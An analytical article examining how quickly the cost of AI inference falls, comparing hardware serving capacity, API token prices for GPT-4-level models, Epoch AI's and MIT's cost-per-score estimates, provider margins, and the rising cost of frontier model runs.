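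Both totals rose mainly because companies installed many more chips. Dividing serving capacity by 8-bit compute removes the effect of chip count and shows that capacity per unit of compute rose about 1.8-fold. That average includes the old chips, so the new ones must have exceeded it. If no old chips went out of use, the new ones added 3.6 times the original serving capacity and 1.6 times the original compute, or 2.25 times as much capacity per unit of compute as the old chips provided.

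Calculating a cost from either total requires knowing how much companies spent. If the money invested in installed chips doubled over the year, serving capacity per dollar rose 2.3-fold. If it grew 2.6-fold, serving capacity per dollar rose 1.8-fold and compute per dollar didn't improve. The 1.8 can't be multiplied by Epoch AI's 1.49 to get a 2.6-fold annual rise in serving capacity per dollar, because the 1.49 covers new purchases up to the end of 2025, while the 1.8 covers all installed chips over a single, later year.

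The rent for a chip depends on demand as well as supply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to serve them. In a shortage, a chip's owner can keep the benefit of better hardware instead of passing it on to customers.

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a measure closer to cost. Its AA-AgentPerf benchmark replays the work of real coding agents to test how many agents a system can serve at once, at an acceptable speed, per megawatt of power. If a system served 1,000 agents per megawatt (an invented figure), each agent would cost $4.57 an hour at the short-term price of $40 million per megawatt-year and $1.11 an hour at the lowest five-year price.

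## The price of GPT-4-level answers through an API

OpenAI's *GPT-4* page still lists the 2023 price of $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. With three input tokens for every output token, the average price is $37.50 per million tokens.

The table follows the cheapest models that match GPT-4 on MMLU, the general-knowledge exam, with prices at the same 3:1 mix.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens | MMLU score |
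|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 86% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 87% |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | $7.50 | 87% |
| September 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 | At least 86% |
| February 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | $0.18 | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.20 | Indirect evidence only |

The scores and the two Gemini prices come from Epoch AI, and the other prices come from OpenAI's own pages. The *GPT-4 Turbo* page lists $10 for input and $30 for output. The *ChatGPT-4o* page lists $5 and $15, which were also GPT-4o's launch prices. OpenAI listed GPT-6 Luna at $0.10 and $0.50 in autumn 2026. The evidence for GPT-6 Luna's level is OpenAI's rating of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) rates that model on par with the best models of a year earlier, which were far better than GPT-4.

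The price fell 208-fold from March 2023 to February 2025, or about 17-fold a year. It then stopped falling, so the drop over the full 42 months to September 2026 was 188-fold, or only about 4.5-fold a year. Google's cheapest text model in November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, still cost $0.18 at the same mix, according to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026).

Companies that host open-weight models may charge less. The price tracker LM Market Cap lists gpt-oss-120b at $0.039 for input and $0.18 for output, or about $0.07 at the usual mix of the two. The evidence conflicts on whether that model matches GPT-4. If it does, the price fell nearly 6-fold a year over 42 months.

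The price stalled partly because providers now put better models at the bottom of their price lists instead of cutting the lowest price. In 2024, DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page listed DeepSeek-V2.5 at $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output. In 2026, DeepSeek offered V4-Flash at the same price. A customer who needs only GPT-4-level answers gets a more capable model for about 20 cents, but can't easily pay less by accepting less capability.

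### How Epoch AI got 9- to 900-fold a year

The best-known analysis of these prices dates from March 2025, close to the end of the steep fall. Epoch AI combined API prices with scores on six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of mathematics problems, the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. It then took four steps:

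1. Set a threshold. Whenever a model beat all earlier models on a benchmark, its score became one.
2. Go through the models in order of release and keep each one that reached the threshold at a lower price than any before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of those prices over time.
4. Convert the slope into an annual factor, provided that at least four models were on the line.

Epoch AI left out reasoning models because they write many more tokens per answer. The median price decline was 50-fold a year. The slowest, 9-fold a year, was for models matching GPT-3.5 Turbo's MMLU score, where the price started at only $2 per million tokens.

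For GPT-4's level on GPQA Diamond, the exam of PhD-level science questions, the rate was 40-fold a year. Six models are on that line:

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 |
| 4 March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 |

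Comparing only the first and last prices gives a decline of 27-fold a year. The fitted line is steeper because most of the drop came in the middle of the period, including a 12-fold drop in a single week.

GPT-4 scored 33% on this exam, only 8 percentage points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Claude 3 Haiku barely reached GPT-4's score. Epoch AI estimates that its own GPQA scores have a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so it's hard to be sure that a model scoring near 33% matches GPT-4.

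One date in the data is also wrong. The $0.13 price for Gemini 1.5 Flash reflects a cut of about 75% that Google made later in the summer, as *Higher Performance, Lower Prices* reports. Correcting the date leaves the rate between 40- and 50-fold.

The choice of benchmark matters much more. Epoch AI's fitted prices imply these rates for GPT-4's own scores:

| Benchmark | GPT-4's score | Models on the line | Annual factor |
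|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86% | 5 | 16× |
| HumanEval | 67% | 7 | 37× |
| GPQA Diamond | 33% | 6 | 40× |
| MATH level 5 | 23% | 5 | about 73× |
| Chatbot Arena | 1,186 points | 6 | about 75× |

Small, cheap models can match GPT-4 at writing short programs or pleasing human judges sooner than they can match its general knowledge, which takes more parameters to store. That may be why the price of matching GPT-4 on MMLU fell most slowly.

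### Four models and a 900-fold rate

The steepest line is for GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. It is based on four models, the minimum required, all from the last eight months of 2024: GPT-4o at $7.50 in May, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00 in June, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 in September and Phi 4 at $0.12 in December.

The price fell 62.5-fold in 214 days, a rate of roughly 1,160-fold per year. A line fitted to all four points gives about 880-fold per year, which Epoch AI rounds to 900.

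This rate depends almost entirely on Phi 4, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. Without it, the other three prices give a rate of 31-fold a year. Phi 4 scored 53%, exactly the threshold. If it had scored one percentage point lower, the next cheap models to qualify would have been DeepSeek-V3 at $0.48 later in December and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.18 in February 2025, and the rate would have been about 150-fold a year. A one-point difference, well within the measurement error, therefore changes the rate about sixfold.

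When Epoch AI excluded models released before 2024, the median rate of price decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. Epoch AI took this as a sign that the decline had recently sped up, but the price of matching GPT-4's MMLU score did not keep falling that fast.

Epoch AI also checked whether cheaper models were simply using more tokens. For the six trends it could test, the cost of running the whole exam fell at a similar rate to the price per token. In the trend with the largest gap, the exam cost fell 200-fold a year and the token price fell 400-fold. It is harder to rule out that models were trained on the exam questions or on material chosen to resemble them, and Epoch AI thinks this has become more common since 2024.

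### The figures people quote

The rule of thumb that prices fall 10-fold a year comes largely from the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024) tracked the price of the cheapest model that scored at least 42% on MMLU. In November 2021 that was GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens, and three years later it was Llama 3.2 3B at $0.06, a 1,000-fold fall. For a score of 83%, the price fell 62-fold in the 20 months after GPT-4's release, or 12-fold a year.

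The first rate depends on the start date. Appenzeller uses the date when anyone could sign up for GPT-3, but OpenAI had already launched the API at $60 in June 2020. Counting from June 2020, the price fell 4.8-fold a year.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the same 10-fold rate in a February 2025 essay and added that the price per token had fallen about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. OpenAI's price lists don't support the second figure. At launch, GPT-4o cost a fifth as much as GPT-4. OpenAI cut the price that summer to $2.50 for input and $10 for output, which its *GPT-4o* page still lists, and that is about a ninth of GPT-4's price.

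Altman may have meant GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024 at $0.15 for input and $0.60 for output. Its input price was 200 times lower than GPT-4's and its output price 100 times lower, an average of 150 times. GPT-4o mini scores lower than GPT-4 on MMLU but slightly higher on the *Rosetta Stone* scale.

Stanford University's AI Index reported that the price of matching GPT-3.5's MMLU score fell 280-fold, from $20 to $0.07, in about 18 months. That would be 43-fold a year. But Epoch AI's data date the same two prices 22 months apart, on 30 November 2022 and 3 October 2024. The correct rate is therefore about 21-fold a year, or 19-fold if the period is counted as 23 calendar months.

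As part of that 280-fold fall, the price dropped tenfold in the first 14 weeks, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo at $2. It then fell more slowly, by about 8-fold a year.

| Figure | Period | Total fall | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller, GPT-3's level | Nov 2021–Nov 2024 | 1,000× | 10× |
| Appenzeller, 83% on MMLU | Mar 2023–Nov 2024 | 62× | 12× |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o at launch | Mar 2023–May 2024 | 5× | 4× |
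| GPT-4 to GPT-4o mini | Mar 2023–July 2024 | 143× | about 40× |
| AI Index, GPT-3.5's level | Nov 2022–Oct 2024 | 280× | 21× |

All of these periods end in 2024, so none of the rates includes the flat stretch that followed.

### Margins, free users and competition

Part of a fall in price can come from thinner margins. A provider that cuts its gross margin from 80% to 30% lowers its prices 3.5-fold with no improvement in technology, but it can't repeat that cut. Shrinking margins therefore can't account for a 200-fold fall, though they could easily account for much of one year's decline. Epoch AI found no clear evidence that they had driven the drops it measured.

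*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's gross margin was around 30% (90% interval 25% to 45%) from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. Revenue was about $6 billion, and the computing needed to serve users cost about $4 billion. OpenAI's margin had been 40% in 2024. Anthropic projected a margin of about 40% in December 2025.

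OpenAI roughly broke even after salaries, marketing and administration, but before paying Microsoft a reported 20% of revenue. These costs exclude research and development, on which OpenAI spent about $5 billion in the four months before GPT-5's release, far more than the $2 billion of gross profit that followed. To cover this spending too, prices would have had to be nearly 80% higher, assuming the same sales volume.

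These are estimates for the whole company, so they can't show whether OpenAI sells any particular API model below cost. They also include users who pay nothing. In 2025, OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on serving its models, about $4.5 billion of it on paying users. Its revenue that year was $13.1 billion, which gives a margin of about 66% on paying users, who in effect cover the cost of serving everyone else. If OpenAI earned more from free users, for example through advertising, it could lower API prices without any technical progress.

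Competition narrows margins most where many companies can sell the same model. According to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, in summer 2024 the hosting company DeepInfra charged $2.70 per million tokens for Llama 3.1 405B, about 66% less than Microsoft's Azure charged for the same model, though speed and service may have differed.

OpenAI's price cuts of 30 July 2026 show how loosely price and cost can be linked. OpenAI reported that rewriting its low-level software had helped cut the cost of serving GPT-5.6 by 20%. It lowered the price of Terra, the mid-range model, by 20% and that of Luna, the cheapest, by 80%, but left the price of Sol, the most capable, unchanged. Luna's reduction must have come partly from other savings or a thinner margin. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), cheaper Chinese open-weight models had put OpenAI and Anthropic under pressure to justify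 their prices.

OpenAI announced at the same time that Luna matched the performance of year-old frontier models at about 6% of their cost per task, a 17-fold fall in a year. At Luna's price the day before, the figure would have been about 30%, a 3.3-fold fall.

### When prices rise

Prices in a product line can also go up when a new version arrives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* page describes the model as roughly equivalent to the "nano" models of earlier families, which makes it possible to follow OpenAI's cheapest line:

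| Model | Input / output | Price at 3:1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | $0.10 / $0.40 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5 nano | $0.05 / $0.40 | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 / $1.25 | $0.46 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, before the cut | about $1.00 / $6.00 | $2.25 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, after the cut | $0.20 / $1.20 | $0.45 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.20 |

LM Market Cap lists the first two prices, and CostBench's *OpenAI API Usage Pricing* lists the third. Luna's original price was 16 times that of GPT-5 nano. GPT-6 Luna, released on 22 September 2026 according to Yotta Labs' *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), reversed most of that increase but still costs 45% more than GPT-5 nano did.

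Google's Flash line has become more expensive too. Gemini 1.5 Flash cost $0.13 after the 2024 cut. Google lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at $0.30 for input and $2.50 for output, or $0.85 at the usual mix. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $1.50, and Morph reports that its price will double on 1 January 2027. In the cheaper Flash-Lite line, version 3.1 costs about three times as much as version 2.5.

The newer models are better, so this doesn't mean that a fixed level of capability became more expensive. But a customer may still have to pay more if the provider withdraws the old version.

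DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro, which it had been selling at $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output. According to Morph, DeepSeek began charging by time of day on 16 August 2026. Its *Models & Pricing* page lists V4-Pro at $0.66 for input and $1.98 for output off-peak, and twice as much at peak times. At the 3:1 mix, the off-peak price is 1.8 times the old one and the peak price is 3.6 times. Peak times cover seven hours each weekday, so a customer with steady use around the clock pays about 2.2 times as much as before. Chip rents were also rising that summer, and higher prices at busy times suggest a shortage of capacity.

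Temporary discounts make single price observations unreliable. OpenAI first promised a promotional price for GPT-5.6 Sol until at least 21 November 2026, then moved the end date to 30 November in a later list. Recording such a price as the regular price will overstate the decline and show an unexplained increase when the discount ends.

### Premium and economy models

A customer can also choose a price class and buy whatever it offers that year. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026, sorted the models into three tiers, and fitted a constant rate of decline to the input prices in each:

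| Tier | Input price per million tokens | Halving time | Annual factor | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Under $0.50 | 1.10 years | 1.9× | 19% |
| Mid | $0.50–5 | 1.55 years | 1.6× | 31% |
| Flagship | Over $5 | 3.59 years | 1.2× | 3% |

These rates are far lower than Epoch AI's because the models in each tier kept improving. The flagship trend line explains almost none of the variation in price, so Du concludes that premium prices do not fall steadily. At the 3:1 mix, GPT-4 cost $37.50 in 2023, GPT-4.5 cost $93.75 in early 2025, and GPT-6.2 Astra costs $16 in late 2026.

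The tiers are a weak point. If price defines a tier, a flagship model that drops to $4 becomes a mid-tier model, and the flagship average can never fall below $5. Du also applies the boundaries inconsistently, naming GPT-4, at $30, as a flagship model but using it as the starting point for the mid-tier decline. The halving times are therefore rough descriptions of the market and shouldn't be used in a forecast.

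Du attributes the high flagship prices mainly to reasoning models, which cost on average 31.5 times as much per token as other models. The average covers four quarters, with ratios between 0.5 and 83. The lowest ratio is from early 2025, when DeepSeek charged $0.55 for input to its reasoning model R1 and OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du argues that the premium must reflect market power, since nobody could profitably sell reasoning at $0.55 if it were inherently expensive, but doesn't show that DeepSeek made a profit at that price.

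Du also dates the start of faster price declines to May 2024, when GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V2 were released, and attributes the change to competition. Du tested many dates and chose the one with the strongest result, so the reported p-value of 0.005 overstates the certainty. By a separate measure that compares a rough quality score with price, models improved 4.1-fold during 2024 but only 3.5% between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, which fits the stalled price of matching GPT-4's MMLU score.

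## The cost of a fixed exam score: Epoch's 13-fold and MIT's 5- to 10-fold yearly fall

Reasoning models have made the price per token a poor guide to the cost of an answer, because they write far more tokens than older models. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports that OpenAI's o1 wrote more than 44 million tokens on seven popular exams, while GPT-4o, which doesn't reason in writing before it answers, wrote about 5.5 million. Running o1 on the exams cost $2,767. Even at GPT-4o's price per token, running o1 would have cost roughly eight times as much as running GPT-4o.

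Two models from the same company can also differ widely in how many tokens they use. On *Razavi-Bench* (2026), a set of questions about analog circuits, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon writes about 3.5 times as many tokens per answer as Gemini 4 Argon. The price per token is the same, so a buyer who switches from Argon to Carbon pays about 3.5 times as much per answer, but a series of token prices would show no change.

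Epoch AI and a team at MIT have therefore measured what it costs to answer exam questions at a fixed score. In its 2025 analysis, Epoch AI had tracked token prices, left out reasoning models, and found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year. By February 2026, it considered that analysis less than ideal evidence and estimated that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

Part of that fall comes from cheaper tokens, thanks to distillation and to engineering such as speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. Models can also learn to use fewer tokens. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning much terser than Claude Sonnet 3.7's.

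### Five exams and an average of 13-fold a year

Roodman and Luke Emberson used five exams covering mathematics, science and games of skill, including GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath and a set of chess puzzles. For a given score, they tracked the lowest cost of reaching it over time. On average, that cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

The cost of a given score on game puzzles fell 39–43% a quarter, or 7- to 10-fold a year. For mathematics it fell 50–52% a quarter, or 16- to 19-fold a year. The difference between these quarterly rates compounds, so after three years a 7-fold yearly fall has cut the cost 343-fold and a 19-fold yearly fall has cut it nearly 6,900-fold.

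Costs on individual exams also did not always fall steadily. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast it could reshape* (2026) reports that FrontierMath costs changed little between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A company that budgeted for a smooth 16-fold yearly fall would have been over budget for most of that time.

Roodman and Bye describe the 13-fold rate as covering five years, but elsewhere Epoch AI says it covers three. The measured data begin in 2023. Coarser evidence suggests a similar rate back to November 2021, when OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone.

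Roodman and Bye also calculate that AI is getting cheaper 18 times faster than lithium batteries did and four times faster than DNA sequencing. These multiples compare how quickly costs halve. Batteries became about 100 times cheaper between 1991 and 2024, so their cost halved about every five years, while the cost of a fixed exam score halves every 3.2 months. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older technologies because it compares three years of measured AI costs with decades of theirs. TechSpot also points out that the computing series stops in 2001 and the electricity series in 1973.

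### From 30 cents to a twenty-fifth of a cent

Roodman and Bye's main example is a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond, which cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question. They report a 725-fold fall (750-fold using the rounded prices).

That is far faster than Epoch's average of 13-fold a year, which would reduce the cost only 47-fold in 18 months (13^1.5).

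Roodman and Bye call the January model o3 and date its release to 31 January 2025. Tabarrok (2026) also calls it o3 in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. But Epoch AI's own table of models dates o3 to 16 April 2025, and the model OpenAI released on 31 January was the smaller o3-mini, so either the name or the date must be wrong. A 725-fold fall to the end of July 2026 is about 80-fold a year if it began in January 2025 and about 165-fold if it began in April.

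The GPQA threshold is also ambiguous, because TechSpot gives it as 81.25% rather than 75%. Both numbers may describe the same threshold, since 81.25% is three quarters of the way from 25%, the score for guessing, to 100%, and so becomes 75% after a correction for guessing.

Luna's price matters most because OpenAI cut it by 80% on 30 July 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) had listed the launch price on 9 July. At the reduced output price of $1.20 per million tokens, $0.0004 buys at most 333 tokens, or about 250 words. Luna must therefore have answered with very little written reasoning. At the launch price, $0.0004 would have bought only 67 tokens, so the figure probably uses the price after the cut. The date of the cut is also just under 18 months after 31 January 2025.

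If so, the same answers would have cost $0.002 each three weeks earlier. The fall would then have been 145-fold over 17 months, or about 32-fold a year instead of 80-fold, unless some other model was cheaper at the time. A single price cut thus accounted for a factor of 5 in the 725-fold fall.

Before the cut, Luna's input price matched that of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model. After the cut, it was a fifth of Haiku's price (Willison, 2026). OpenAI may have based the launch price more on competitors' prices than on its own costs.

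### New levels get cheaper fastest

The rate also depends on how long ago a model first reached the score. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level falls 66% a quarter (75-fold a year), slowing to 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later.

Suppose the log rate slows evenly between those two points and then stays at the lower value. A question that costs $1 when a model first reaches the level would then cost:

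| Age of the level | Cost with slowing | Cost at a constant 13-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| New | $1 | $1 |
| 1 year | 2.7 cents | 7.7 cents |
| 2 years | 0.28 cents | 0.59 cents |
| 3 years | 0.06 cents | 0.05 cents |

The two paths nearly meet after three years, so the 13-fold average is a fair long-run estimate for a brand-new level, though it underestimates the fall in cost at first. For a level that is already two years old, it greatly overestimates the fall. A company that spends $100,000 a year on such a level can expect to pay about $21,000 for the same work a year later, compared with the $7,700 that a 13-fold fall would give.

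Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level, until competition and better technology bring the price down. Another possible explanation is that the first model to reach a score may do so only by writing at great length, while later models can use far fewer tokens. Once a model answers in 300 tokens, the cost can fall much further only if the price per token falls, and providers of the cheapest models have been slow to cut that price. The price of GPT-4-level answers stalled after early 2025, which fits this explanation.

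There is less evidence on old levels, though. The data begin in 2023, and only scores that a model had reached by about mid-2024 were two years old by the time of the study. All of those scores predate reasoning models, and the cost of levels that reasoning models reached first may fall differently over time.

### Losses, retries and human checks

Some readers of Roodman and Bye's summary doubted that the price of an exam score is a good measure of the cost of AI. One of them, Nils H. Lehr, asked how the figures account for AI companies' losses. If investors pay part of each customer's bill, some of the fall in price comes from subsidy. Lehr expected the curve to be much flatter with the losses added back.

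However, a growing subsidy, like a shrinking margin, can explain much of one year's fall but little of a fall over many years. At 13-fold a year, the cost falls about 2,200-fold in three years. A subsidy that grew from nothing to half of providers' costs would account for only 2-fold of that. OpenAI's estimated gross margin of 30% in late 2025 also suggests that its customers' payments covered the cost of serving them.

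A commenter named Mira raised a harder objection, that finished work in a business also needs retries, software to run and check the model, and a person to approve the result. Mira expected the total cost of a completed, checkable task to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year.

Suppose the model's part of a task costs 30 cents and a human check costs 50 cents. If the model's cost falls 13-fold in a year, the total drops from 80 cents to about 52, or by 35%. Another 13-fold fall would save only about 2 cents more. The 13-fold rate therefore applies only to spending on model output, and other costs need their own rates.

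### MIT's regression on archived prices

The MIT team, Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch, Matthias Mertens and Neil Thompson, studied a shorter period in *The Price of Progress*. They collected token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis's pages. For each model and date, they used the lowest price any provider charged. They multiplied that price by the number of tokens the model had used in Epoch AI's tests to get the cost of running the whole exam once.

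The three exams were GPQA Diamond, a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified, in which a model fixes bugs in real software. The team had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench.

They fitted this equation to each exam separately:

ln(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + β₂ × t

Here t is time in years. The middle term uses the odds of a correct answer, so going from 50% to 75% and going from 75% to 90% count as equally large gains, because each triples the odds. This suits exams, where points get harder to gain near the top. β₁ is the extra cost of a better score at a given time, and β₂ is the change in cost over time at a given score. The cost falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so a β₂ of −1.67 means a 5.3-fold yearly fall.

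For its main estimates, the team dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. The remaining models are on the Pareto frontier, and a buyer who cares only about score and cost would choose among them.

| Exam | Models included | Annual factor | 90% interval | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Pareto | 5.3× | 2.4–11.5 | 53 |
| GPQA Diamond | All | 3.8× | 2.1–6.8 | 135 |
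| AIME | Pareto | 11.7× | 5.3–25.9 | 42 |
| AIME | All | 7.0× | 3.7–13.2 | 109 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Pareto | 4.7× | 0.7–32.2 | 13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 1.6× | 0.4–6.9 | 21 |

The headline range of 5- to 10-fold a year summarises the Pareto rows. The SWE-bench interval includes factors below 1, which mean rising costs, so those data don't establish that the cost of a given score fell.

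Restricting the sample makes the fall steeper. A new model stays in the sample only if it costs less than every earlier model that scored at least as high. Even if costs varied at random around a constant average, the record low would keep dropping. The steeper rate is right for a buyer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model, but it overstates how quickly models in general got cheaper. The MIT team thinks many of the excluded models were built for speed or for abilities that these exams don't test.

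The team excluded price increases, which makes the fall look faster. These increases usually occurred when a cheap provider stopped offering an old model, and customers who still needed that model had to pay the higher price. The team also treated errors as independent, although some observations are successive prices of the same model, so the true intervals are probably wider than the published ones.

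When the team grouped models by GPQA score, the cost fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They found no good fit for scores between 40% and 60%, where costs dropped suddenly, perhaps because of competition.

They suggest that developers of stronger models may have made more use of distillation and mixture-of-experts. Their data partly support this, since open-weight models without mixture-of-experts stopped improving at around 60% on GPQA and were the cheapest choice only at low scores. But models also reached the higher bands most recently. The difference between 31-fold and 1.7-fold may therefore be the effect Roodman and Bye found when they sorted levels by age, and 20 months of data are too few to tell whether it comes from how high a level is or how recently models reached it.

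### Hardware, competition and algorithms

The MIT team also divided the fall into three causes. They assumed that providers can't charge much more than their costs for open-weight models, because any company can offer the same model for less. The trend for open-weight models should then exclude changes in profit margins, and dividing it by the yearly improvement in chips leaves the contribution of better algorithms. Their figures for the Pareto models work out as follows:

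| | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All Pareto models | 5.3× | 11.7× |
| Open-weight Pareto models | 4.6× | 4.7× |
| Competition (first row ÷ second row) | 1.2× | 2.5× |
| Hardware | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Algorithms (second row ÷ hardware) | 3.2× | 3.3× |

The two exams give almost the same figure for algorithms, about 3-fold a year, but both estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals are 1.5 to 6.8 for GPQA and 1.4 to 7.9 for AIME.

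The assumption about margins is the most doubtful. In comments on an earlier version of the study, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues agreed with a reader that many providers set their prices with fast responses in mind. They hoped that using the cheapest provider's price for each model would reduce the problem. But even cheap providers can have wide margins. DeepSeek, one of the cheapest sources of its own open-weight models, has reported that its revenue would be about 6.5 times its serving costs if every user paid the full price of its more expensive model.

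A constant margin cancels out of the rate, however wide it is, but a shrinking margin gets counted as algorithmic progress. If open-weight prices fell from three times cost to twice cost in a year, competition would account for 1.5-fold of the measured fall, and the algorithmic part of the GPQA figure would drop from 3.2-fold to 2.1-fold.

The estimate for competition attributes the whole gap between the overall trend and the open-weight trend to margins, but OpenAI or Google may have improved their methods faster than developers of open-weight models. This is quite possible for AIME, because training on mathematics problems improved quickly in those years and closed developers made much of that progress first.

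The choice of hardware figure has a modest effect on the estimate of algorithmic progress. The team assumed that the cost of a fixed amount of computing falls 30% a year, which gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.7, or 1.43. A 30% yearly gain in performance per dollar, the figure in the title of the analysis they used, would give 1.30. Epoch AI's newer estimate is 1.49, and H100 rental prices fell about 1.26-fold a year over roughly the same period. Dividing out these alternatives leaves a 3.1- to 3.7-fold yearly fall on GPQA attributed to algorithms.

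However, chips may have improved more for serving models than for arithmetic in general. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that serving capacity grew much faster than 8-bit computing capacity. If the hardware gain for serving were 2.3-fold a year, only a 2-fold gain would remain for algorithms. Li's data cover a later year, so the 2-fold figure is a possible lower estimate, not a correction.

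Removing the Pareto restriction changes the estimate most. Across all open-weight models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year. Dividing by the hardware gain leaves 0.85, which would mean algorithms got worse. For AIME, the same calculation gives 1.9-fold. The 3-fold estimate therefore describes progress among the most economical open-weight models, not across the industry.

In the earlier version of their paper, Gundlach and his co-authors removed the effect of hardware differently, by comparing old and new models at prices from a single period, mostly May 2025, when all providers had access to the same chips. For a fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, a regression on open-weight token prices gave a fall of 3- to 4-fold a year. Following only the cheapest models in each band of scores gave about 12-fold. Input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices,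 so users of reasoning models, who pay mostly for output, benefit less.

The team also cites an experimental study of energy use that found a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025, after allowing for hardware. That is about 1.8-fold a year, which supports the lower end of their range better than the middle.

"Algorithms" here means everything left after the other two steps, including distillation, better training data, mixture-of-experts, more efficient scheduling of requests and quantisation (storing a model's parameters as less precise numbers). Many of these make a model cheaper to run but not cheaper to train, so this figure can't replace the similar one for training compute.

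### Running the best model costs more every year

The cost of running the best available model on the MIT team's three exams rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of a fixed score fell. Some models cost thousands of dollars to run through SWE-bench once.

The cost of matching a given score can fall while the cost of setting a record rises, because the best model keeps changing. In the team's example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper, but the next small improvement needs 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one did. The team's ranges imply that if a record run costs $100 this year, matching it next year would cost $10 to $20, and setting a new record would cost $300 to $1,800.

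The exact rate is very uncertain because the team had only seven record-setting models for GPQA and five for each of the other two exams. A single expensive model can therefore change the slope considerably. In one of their regressions on the AIME record-setters, higher cost is associated with lower scores, which is more likely an accident of having five data points than a real effect.

The Pareto models give better evidence of how much progress came from spending more. The team measured improvement on the log-odds scale, with and without holding cost fixed. On GPQA, improvement was 1.30 a year when cost could vary and 0.68 when it was fixed, so about half of the improvement was associated with higher spending. A buyer whose best option scored 50% could expect about 79% a year later by following the trend in spending, but only 66% on a fixed budget.

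Holding cost fixed made less difference on the other exams, lowering the yearly improvement from 2.6 to 2.2 on AIME and from 1.1 to 0.89 on SWE-bench. The team suggests that reinforcement learning helped most on those two exams and improved scores without directly raising the cost of running a model.

Toby Ord expects the opposite from reinforcement learning. As Epoch AI summarises his argument, this training helps mainly by enabling models to make good use of longer outputs, and customers pay for the extra length every time they use the model. Ord compared two curves that OpenAI published for o1. Using 100 times as much computing to answer questions raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the training curve is half as steep, matching the gain from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much training.

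Epoch AI considers these data thin, partly because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axis. It also objects that Ord looked only at models that were the best available when they came out. If a large programming job costs $50,000 with the first model able to do it, and costs then fall 10-fold a year, the same job costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. Only buyers who need the job done as soon as a model can do it have to pay $50,000.

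Evaluators want to learn what new models can do as early as possible. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk by an Epoch AI researcher, explains that models do better the more one spends on running them, so testing the limits of a new model is expensive even as the performance of earlier models gets cheaper.

*Razavi-Bench* has more recent figures for the price of the last few points. Its 150 answers cost under $3 for a score of about 88% and about $8 for 95%, or roughly 70 cents for each added point. The last 3.5 points to the top score cost another $20, or nearly $6 a point. The most expensive models, recent versions of Claude, cost more than twice as much as Gemini 4 Carbon and didn't score higher.

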